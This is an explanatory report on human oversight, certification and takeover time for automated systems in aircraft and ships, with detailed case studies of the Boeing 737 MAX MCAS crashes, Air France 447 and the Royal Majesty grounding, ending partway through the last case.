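# Human oversight and emergency procedures for AI in aircraft, ships and yachts

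## What oversight and certification mean for aircraft and vessels

Aircraft, ships and yachts have carried automatic systems for generations, and some newer systems can navigate, avoid collisions, dock or land without human action. Human oversight is the ability of a responsible person to understand what such a system is doing, check its decisions and intervene in time. In certification, a public authority, or a body working on its behalf, examines a craft, the company that runs it and its crew before allowing them into service. When certifiers approve an automatic system, they usually also accept the assumption that someone will notice a failure, understand it and respond correctly in time.

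### Automation, machine learning and remote operation

People use the word "autonomous" for arrangements that have little in common. Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote. An airliner's autopilot holds an altitude by comparing the measured height with the selected one and moving the controls according to fixed formulas, and a ship's autopilot does much the same with a compass heading and a rudder. In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A neural network, the most common kind of machine-learned program, can find a runway in an aircraft's camera image, and similar networks pick out boats and buoys in images from a ship's camera. In remote operation, the person controlling the craft is not on board. The pilot of a large drone flies it from a ground station, and an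 operator in a remote operations centre (ROC) ashore can steer a cargo ship over a data link.

A remotely operated ship may use no machine learning, and a neural network in a cockpit may only advise the pilot. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, separates autonomy from the use of machine learning in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code that it invited governments to apply from July 2026. The code calls a process "autonomous" if it determines control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, however engineers built the software. A ship comes under the code if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do, and more automation alone does not meet that test.

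How engineers built the software matters a great deal to a certifier. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets out the conventional route in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment for large aeroplanes. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many internal states, so the manufacturer uses development assurance. The manufacturer defines all the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. This method works because someone can state in advance what the software should do.

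Nobody can write a complete list of requirements for recognising a runway from pixel values at dusk, in rain, with snow over half the markings. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explained that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, and that the system's performance depends heavily on its training and operational data. A change in operating context or an update to the model can also affect performance. Certifiers therefore want evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished program, an approach EASA calls learning assurance.

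### Acting, approving and supervising

The person's role also varies. Someone who acts does the flying or steering, perhaps with advice from a machine, as when a watch officer reads a collision warning and turns the ship. Someone who approves decides whether to accept what the machine proposes. For example, the navigation system works out a course change to avoid a fishing boat, and the ship holds its course until the officer accepts. Someone who supervises watches a system carry out its own decisions and can override it, which means taking control of a function from the automated or remote system running it.

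Approving and supervising can look alike on a control panel, but they differ when the person does nothing. If the person is distracted, a machine that needs approval waits to act, even if a fishing boat is still ahead, while a supervised machine carries on, rightly or wrongly.

Regulators have most to say about supervision. IMO expects the crew or remote operators in charge of an autonomous ship to be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise it and verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it if required. A human master remains responsible in every mode of operation. The people in charge should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over, though that provision does not specify a number of seconds. EASA, which sorts AI systems into levels partly by how much the human still does, warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. To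 do the job, that person needs training, alerts and a means of override and recovery. Operators may trust a system too much or too little, and they need to recognise its errors to know when to override it.

### How an aircraft gains approval

Aviation requires separate approval for the aircraft, its operation and its crew. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the counterpart of shipping's IMO, maintains separate international standards for each. ICAO's *Operational Safety* lists these as annexes on airworthiness, the operation of aircraft and personnel licensing. National and regional authorities base their regulations on these standards.

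An aircraft needs a type certificate, which is an aviation authority's approval of its design. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes four steps, and the manufacturer bears the burden of proof throughout. First, the manufacturer presents a reasonably mature design, and the requirements in force on the date of application become the starting point for the "certification basis". Second, the manufacturer proposes how it will demonstrate compliance with each requirement, and EASA must accept the proposal. Third, the design goes through a long phase of analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. EASA's experts review documents and witness tests during this phase, with closer scrutiny where the risk is greater. Fourth, EASA issues the certificate if the results satisfy its experts.

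Certifying a large aircraft usually takes five to seven years, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*. New automation often involves design features that the existing rules did not foresee. The explainer describes how EASA handled such a feature when Airbus wanted to build a new kind of fuel tank into the fuselage of its A321XLR. EASA wrote "special conditions" on crash safety, fire and occupant protection. The project involved more than 400 joint technical meetings and 900 hours of test flying, even though the A321XLR is a variant of an aircraft already in service. EASA also has to approve the organisation that designs the aircraft. After certification, the manufacturer must report occurrences that could lead to an unsafe condition and propose corrections.

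Aviation authorities in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe validate one another's type certificates under mutual agreements, so one authority's judgement about a system, or about the pilots who will use it, can influence decisions outside its own territory.

To fly an aircraft commercially, an airline needs an approved design and must also follow operating rules. ICAO's *Flight Operations* sets out the subjects these rules cover, including the air operator certificate, the contents of the operations manual, flight crew and fatigue management. Pilots also need licences. A new automatic function may therefore pass its technical tests and still require changes to the manual or training.

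### How a ship gains approval

The primary responsibility for regulating a ship lies with its flag administration, the authority of the country where the owner registers it. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, that country must exercise effective control over its ships and take the measures needed for safety at sea. Treaties agreed through IMO, chiefly the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), set common technical requirements.

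Flag administrations are responsible for surveying ships, but many lack the staff, expertise or global reach to do so. They may delegate the work to recognised organisations. IMO's *Recognized Organizations* states that the flag state remains responsible after delegating, and should monitor these organisations and conduct supplementary surveys of its own.

The recognised organisation is often a classification society, a body that publishes technical rules for ships and checks ships against them. Marine insurers started the practice at Lloyd's coffee house in London in the eighteenth century. According to *Classification societies* (2022), by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), surveyors review a ship's plans, attend its construction and sea trials, and survey it periodically once it is in service. If a ship loses its class, the flag administration generally invalidates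 its statutory construction and equipment certificates.

IACS states plainly that classification also has limits. A surveyor may go aboard only once in twelve months and inspects only a sample. The certificate is not a warranty of seaworthiness. Classification generally doesn't cover the number and qualifications of the crew or how the owner operates the ship, and these are large exclusions for an automatic system that relies on a watchful officer.

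The International Safety Management (ISM) Code requires a shipping company to set safety objectives and maintain a safety management system (Cayman Islands Shipping Registry, 2026). According to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, the company receives a Document of Compliance, and each ship receives a Safety Management Certificate once its management on board follows the approved system.

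Ship crews hold certificates under STCW, a 1978 convention on training and watchkeeping. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* lists automation as one reason for the current overhaul. The review has identified more than 400 gaps and is planned to finish in 2029 or 2030. Ships with autonomous functions can therefore enter service some years before the revised convention is ready.

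### How safe is safe enough

Aviation has a numerical answer for large aeroplanes. Engineers grade each failure condition, meaning the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it, and the tolerated probability falls as the effect gets worse. The FAA uses this scale:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Upper limit on average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³, for reference only |
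| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure means once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate that many. Regulators derived the figure roughly, starting from a tolerable risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour and, according to the older European guidance *AMJ 25.1309*, dividing it equally among the failure conditions that would prevent a safe landing. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that one accident in 10 million hours, divided among 100 such conditions, leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. The figure of 100 is an assumption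 about a typical large aircraft rather than the result of a count.

Meeting the 10⁻⁹ target is not enough on its own, because the FAA treats the calculation as support for engineering judgement and separately requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the probability of that failure occurring together with a failed warning must also meet the target.

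If a manufacturer's safety case depends on a pilot's response, the FAA asks the manufacturer to verify that the system gives the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. The FAA does not ask for a probability of human error, because it does not consider estimating one feasible. If the indication seems recognisable and the workload tolerable, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that the crew will respond satisfactorily. Otherwise, it has to change the task or the system.

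A hypothetical case shows how much that judgement can matter. Suppose a malfunction occurs once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵) and destroys the aeroplane only if the crew fail to respond. If the crew are assumed always to respond, the malfunction might count as major and meet its target. But if crews missed it one time in a hundred, the aeroplane would be lost at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. The 2024 guidance also emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them, as the US Congress instructed.

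Conventional ships have no general scale like aviation's. Their rules have been mostly prescriptive, specifying how to build something but not how rarely it may fail. *Use of Probability Concept*, an annex to the international code for high-speed craft, says that designers of traditional craft worked to a level of risk "intuitively accepted without having to be defined". High-speed craft are the exception, because their code has a scale similar to aviation's, running from minor to catastrophic effects. The annex prints the American and European aviation scales beside it.

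Since the 1990s, IMO has been moving towards rules that set a goal and leave the means open because it concluded, according to its *Goal-based standards*, that prescriptive rules could not cope with new designs. Under IMO's *Guidelines for the approval of alternatives and equivalents* (2013), a flag administration can also approve an unusual design as an alternative or equivalent to what the rules prescribe. The IMO code for autonomous ships builds on that procedure and calls for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The applicant and the flag administration must agree what this means in each case, which is difficult when no numerical safety level was ever set for the conventional ship.

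### Time to take over

Takeover time is the time a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and gain effective control. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so a person or a system must fly it from the moment of failure until it lands. A helicopter can hover, but it still needs control and burns fuel. At 250 knots an airliner covers about 1.3 kilometres in ten seconds. The FAA therefore wants a warning of a potentially catastrophic sequence of events to alert the crew while they and the aeroplane are still able to prevent the catastrophe.

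A ship at 15 knots covers less than 80 metres in the same ten seconds, and it can sometimes slow down, stop or anchor while people work out what has gone wrong. But a large ship needs many times its own length to stop, and its rudder loses effect as it slows. Once stopped, it drifts with wind and current, perhaps towards rocks or across a busy shipping lane. Stopping is therefore not the right response to every emergency, and IMO asks for a risk assessment of each fallback state, the condition a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope (its defined capabilities and limits).

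Some of the ten cases that follow are accidents involving conventional automation, included because they show what happens when a crew does not respond as the designers or the operator expected, and because they did much to shape the present rules. Systems already in service show what authorities have been willing to accept, while proposals such as airliners with a single pilot at the controls show what is still disputed. The rulebooks show what certifiers now ask for, including from machine learning. The cases cover both aviation and shipping because aviation has more developed methods for calculating the probability of failure, while shipping has gone further in writing down what a remote supervisor must be able to do. Yachts are included because they use some of the same technology, yet IMO wrote its new code for cargo ships.

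## Boeing 737 MAX and the assumption that pilots would respond in seconds

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners that had taken off minutes earlier, and on both a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning, and it worked as specified. The safety case was wrong because it relied on pilots to recognise a malfunction and begin correcting it within about four seconds.

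### How MCAS worked

A 737 has two surfaces at the tail that raise or lower the nose, the elevator and the horizontal stabiliser. The pilot moves the elevator by pulling or pushing the control column. The stabiliser is larger and sits ahead of the elevator. Its angle sets the trim, and a trimmed aeroplane holds its attitude without anyone pulling or pushing the column. Pilots adjust the stabiliser with electric switches on the control wheel or by turning a trim wheel by hand. If the stabiliser is far out of position, the pilot has to pull hard all the time to fly level.

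The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), explained that these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, was high. A wing stalls if that angle grows too large. Boeing added MCAS to counteract the nose-up tendency at higher speeds, and later extended it to low speeds.

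MCAS could act when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, then moved it back once the angle had fallen. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their electric switches. But if the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again. With a working sensor the cycle would soon end, because lowering the nose reduces the angle. A sensor stuck at a high reading did not register the change, so MCAS activated again about five seconds after each correction.

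The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one. After the accidents, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) criticised the lack of sensor voting, in which a system cross-checks several readings, and the lack of effective limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

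### What the crews saw, heard and did

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar fitted Lion Air's aircraft with a replacement left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and did not stop. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. MCAS activated once the flaps were up, and the crew corrected it several times before noticing that the aeroplane was trimming itself. The captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. They reported the speed and altitude faults to the engineers, but not the stick shaker or their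 use of the switches.

Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the first officer called out that the airspeeds disagreed, then that the altitudes did. Heqasked air traffic control what the radar showed. When the flaps came up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

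The captain countered MCAS each time, while the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read from it between controllers' instructions to change heading. The crew never identified a runaway stabiliser. About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The captain had usually held the trim switches for several seconds at a time, but the first officer mostly pressed them for one or two, too briefly to undo each MCAS movement. The first officer was pulling on the column with up to 93 pounds of force (about 42 kilograms) as the aircraft dived.

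On Ethiopian 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59 degrees above the right. The NTSB later concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. Again the stick shaker started and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and this time a general caution alert also came on. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement and all of a second one, so the aeroplane remained out of trim.

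The pilots discussed the cut-out switches and, according to the flight data, used them, but they still had to keep pulling on the column. The first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain it was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two very brief electric trim inputs, a sign that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft began its final dive.

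### The procedure for a runaway stabiliser

Boeing expected a crew facing this malfunction to follow an existing emergency procedure, in which the pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle if they are on, set both cut-out switches to CUTOUT, and trim by hand. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered airlines to expand the procedure in the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down movements, and stressed that the switches should stay in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

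The switches disconnect the motor from MCAS, but they also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim. The aeroplane is manageable if the pilots restore the trim electrically before using the switches, but if it is still badly out of trim when they use them, they can correct it only with the hand wheel.

The manual trim wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as the stabiliser moves further from its proper position. The force of the air grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it is nearly twice as great at 340 knots as at 250. Pulling back on the column makes the wheel even harder to turn, because the raised elevator adds to the load on the stabiliser. On Ethiopian 302, the engines remained at take-off thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

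JATR recommended that the procedure put more emphasis on restoring the trim electrically, and that certifiers account for the possibility of crews using the switches too early. Pilots learning to fly the MAX practised handling a runaway stabiliser in the simulator, but the syllabus did not specifically cover how speed affects the force needed to turn the trim wheel. Boeing's engineering simulator could not have revealed how hard the wheel could be to turn either, because its trim wheel did not reproduce the resistance of the real one.

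### How the design passed certification

Boeing considered that MCAS might activate wrongly and move the stabiliser as far as its software allowed. It classified this failure as "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so MCAS was allowed to rely on one sensor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators as saying that this reliance met the certification requirements because of incorrect assumptions about crews and an incomplete review of the cockpit effects.

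NTSB investigators identified four assumptions that Boeing used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the column, for example by re-trimming.
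- Trained crews would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

FAA rules and guidance supported these assumptions. The guidance commonly allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The first activations on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds, which at the same rate would have moved the stabiliser about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees.

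The four-second assumption had a weak basis. JATR traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and found no studies supporting the assumed times. The FAA had written the guidance for test pilots, who were to wait three seconds after recognising a fault before recovering, to allow for an ordinary pilot's delay. Manufacturers seem to have treated this as a prediction that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. But test pilots know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

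Boeing also checked its classification with pilots in the engineering simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS activation, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to an MCAS malfunction regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. The test therefore left out the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the faulty sensor would also trigger. Unlike the simulator pilots, the accident crews had to find the trim problem among several others, some of which called for a different checklist.

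The repeated activations also did not receive proper scrutiny. Boeing reasoned that several were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. Much of the safety case therefore depended on the third assumption, which failed on both accident flights. JATR found a further gap in Boeing's analysis of combined failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing had examined only the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. The company already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS, and nobody worked out what a single false reading would do with MCAS installed.

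The numerical part of the safety case had a similar weakness. An MCAS failure graded "hazardous" had a probability limit of 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly), so the system itself had to meet a limit of only 10⁻⁴. In JATR's view, the 10⁻³ figure came from a method for choosing flight-test cases and did not belong in this calculation.

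Boeing's formal safety analysis also covered an early version of the MCAS software, which had values for high speed only. Boeing considered high speed the critical case. Engineers added low-speed values during flight testing, and the FAA certified a later version, but JATR found no documented safety analysis of either version. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual for pilots in early 2016, around the time of the low-speed change. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of the function.

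The FAA was poorly placed to catch these problems. It had delegated much of the certification work to a unit of about 1,500 people within Boeing, overseen by an FAA office of 45. The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS-related safety documents for itself, but later delegated that too. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the older 737. Because the MAX was a variant of that aircraft, certification concentrated on what had changed and what the changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, so their new role in controlling the stabiliser got little attention. JATR's members believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though JATR did not object to delegation itself.

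### The redesign and the change in the law

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the trim as separate safety issues. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the column. Safety now depends much less on how quickly a pilot diagnoses the fault. Boeing also revised the manuals, and the FAA required simulator training before pilots returned to the aircraft.

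The NTSB was more concerned about the certification process, which was still in use for other aircraft. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked for a reassessment of the MAX and every other airliner type certified in the United States, wherever the safety case assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded control movement. It said manufacturers should consider all the alerts that could accompany the failure. It also asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators, develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to develop design standards for cockpit tools that direct a crew to the most urgent action, and then to require their installation.

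Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers that significantly change an existing airliner to assess the effects of failures on the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and to update the assessment as the design changes. They must also tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew. These provisions address particular failings in the MCAS case, but the Act does not specify what response time is realistic.

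The FAA took longer to replace its guidance on safety assessment. The version that applied to the MAX dated from 1988, and an expert group had recommended replacing it in 2001. JATR called it "geriatric". The FAA issued a new rule and new guidance in August 2024, and both still apply in 2026. Manufacturers may still assume that pilots will respond satisfactorily if the manufacturers judge the indications and workload acceptable. That judgement was wrong on the MAX, and its reliability in future will depend on the tests used to support it.

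Research has not yet produced a better estimate of how quickly pilots respond. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (2023), a study for the FAA, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra analysed 20 pilots' reports and five accidents, including both MAX crashes. They found that experienced crews made well-reasoned and timely decisions, and that time pressure and workload affected how crews responded. They did not quantify the responses, and they described their insights as somewhat speculative.

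The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliner variants after December 2022 unless their alerting systems complied with the newest standard, which the MAX did not fully meet. As the deadline arrived, Congress exempted two unfinished variants, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In exchange, Boeing must add a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. It must also fit both to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. At the end of 2025 the FAA had certified neither variant, so the three years had not begun.

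### Would better training have been enough?

The case for training starts with the Lion Air crew who used the cut-out switches and landed safely in Jakarta, despite having the same faulty sensor as the crew who died the next morning. Ethiopian 302's pilots also had information that both Lion Air crews lacked, because Boeing had sent all MAX operators instructions on MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's position that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have let the crew recover.

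Ethiopian investigators disagreed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official final report on flight 302, blamed Boeing alone and described the dive as unrecoverable, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). French investigators joined the Americans in criticising the report. The French agency BEA's accident page lists "inappropriate actions by the crew" (in French) alongside the damaged sensor and the activation of MCAS.

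The American and French criticism is persuasive as an account of flight 302. The crew would have had a much better chance if they had reduced thrust and restored the trim electrically before using the cut-out switches. However, they had received written instructions but no formal training in the new failure, and they did use the switches those instructions emphasised. Practice in a simulator with a realistic trim wheel might well have helped.

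The argument is much weaker as a defence of the original design. Even the crew who landed safely corrected several activations before diagnosing the problem, and the captain then briefly reconnected the motor. That was good airmanship, but not the response Boeing had assumed. The NTSB compared the three flights and found that the pilots responded differently on each and never as assumed. Two of the three flights crashed, killing everyone on board. Three flights are too few to yield a reliable failure rate, but they show that the correct response was not certain.

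Training is also a limited remedy. JATR recalled that after the Helios Airways accident in 2005, the FAA ordered 737 crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of a major US airline's 737 when the warning sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. Boeing's design instructions called for engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or reduce it through design features and warnings, before relying on pilots, but with MCAS the company relied on pilots first. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and comparing the two would have stopped MCAS on all three flights before the pilots had to diagnose the problem.

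## Crews who misread their automation on Air France 447, Royal Majesty and HMNZS Manawanui

The crews of Air France flight 447, the cruise ship Royal Majesty and the navy ship HMNZS Manawanui knew they had an autopilot, unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who first had to discover that an automatic system was acting. They misjudged whether the autopilot was on, what information it was using, or which tasks were left to them. Mode confusion, a crew's mistaken belief about which automatic mode is active or what it will do next, played a part in all three accidents. All three craft used conventional software with no machine learning.

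### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure so the computers can calculate airspeed. The captain was on a rest break, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots in the cockpit was flying. The times below come from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

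| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:16 | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds. The aircraft is starting a climb that reaches 7,000 feet a minute. |
| 02:10:36 | The left airspeed display recovers after 29 seconds of false readings. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling. |
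| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The aircraft was flyable when the autopilot disconnected. It had been cruising with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and the pilots could have held roughly that attitude, with normal cruise thrust, until the probes cleared. But the central warning screen showed no message that the airspeed was unreliable. It listed several consequences of the fault and showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thought could lead a crew to fear flying too fast.

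When the A330's computers rejected the airspeed data, they also switched the flight controls from "normal law", which prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The second pilot read the change aloud, but the pilot flying may not have understood it. BEA suggested that he may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

The flight director's mode also changed. Its bars on the attitude display show a pilot how to steer, and before the fault they had guided the aircraft at its cruise altitude. They disappeared, then came back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out the new mode. BEA considered it likely that the pilot flying followed the bars, perhaps believing they would keep him at the cruise altitude.

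The stall warning on Air France 447 was misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds because the measured speeds had become invalid, although the wing was by then deeply stalled. About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The speeds became valid again and the warning restarted.

BEA could only infer what the two men believed from their words and control movements, and it offered several possible reasons for the continued pulling on the sidestick. The pilot flying said he had the impression that they "have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes, so he may have mistaken the shaking of the stall for that of an overspeed. The other pilot told the captain that he did not understand the situation.

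The pilots could have recognized the error from the attitude display and the altimeter. An aircraft with its nose 15 degrees up and its engines near full power should not be losing 10,000 feet a minute, and a stall is the obvious explanation. Earlier, the procedure for unreliable airspeed would have had them switch off the flight director and fly a known combination of attitude and thrust, but neither pilot called for it.

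BEA's study of earlier incidents suggests that the two co-pilots were not unusually poor pilots. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. All three Air France pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, but in that exercise the readings disagreed without the stream of messages that the real failure produced. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they knew that one was coming.

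Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes had deficiencies. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, modifications began two days before the crash, and EASA had earlier decided not to make them mandatory. EASA made them mandatory later in 2009. BEA made 41 recommendations to various authorities, on subjects including pilot training, simulators and cockpit ergonomics. Since 2019, airlines in the United States have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed. Congress had ordered new training rules mainly because of another stall accident, near Buffalo in 2009.

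### Royal Majesty

Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The three-year-old ship had an integrated bridge system, which combined radar, navigation and steering at one console. Within about an hour, the GPS antenna cable had separated from its connector. The receiver switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using heading, speed and elapsed time. The autopilot followed these estimates, so it no longer corrected for wind or current. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) calculated that the current raised by a 16-knot wind could carry the ship about eight miles off course in a day, and the wind pushing on its tall sides added to the drift.

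| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:52 | The GPS receiver first loses its satellite data. From 13:11 the loss is permanent. |
| 10 June, 19:20 | The ship passes a buoy that the chief officer takes for the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights. The second officer takes no action. |
| 21:45 | The master asks whether the second officer has seen the next buoy. He says yes, but he has not. |
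| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead. |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off its track. |

Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Throughout the voyage, the map on the main console showed the ship on its planned track. The only sign of trouble was on the GPS receiver, in the chart room behind the console. It had chirped for one second and then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters, meaning dead reckoning and no satellite solution. The officers knew what these letters meant, but all testified that they had not noticed them on this voyage. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

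Raytheon's GPS receiver marked its data as invalid whenever it was using dead reckoning, and Raytheon expected other equipment to check for the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to do so because the company expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields or a frozen position. The NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to check for the mark.

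The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. But after the cable failed, the GPS and the autopilot were both calculating position by dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log. Their positions agreed almost exactly, so the alarm stayed silent for the rest of the voyage. The officers had come to rely on the alarm because it had usually sounded when the GPS gave trouble.

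Several ordinary checks would have shown that the ship was off course. It had a working receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of GPS, and after the grounding this receiver gave the correct position. The chief officer and the navigator said they had compared the two systems from time to time, but the NTSB found that nobody was doing so deliberately. The depth alarm, normally set at three metres under the keel, was still at zero, where it had been set in harbour. At the usual setting it might have given 40 minutes' warning. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the error.

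Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. It fits the officers' failure to notice two small letters on a receiver that had served the ship well for three years. The second officer's behaviour that evening was worse, and is an example of what psychologists call automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated display over evidence that contradicts it. He still trusted the map after he had missed a buoy and received reports of lights that did not belong on his route. He explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

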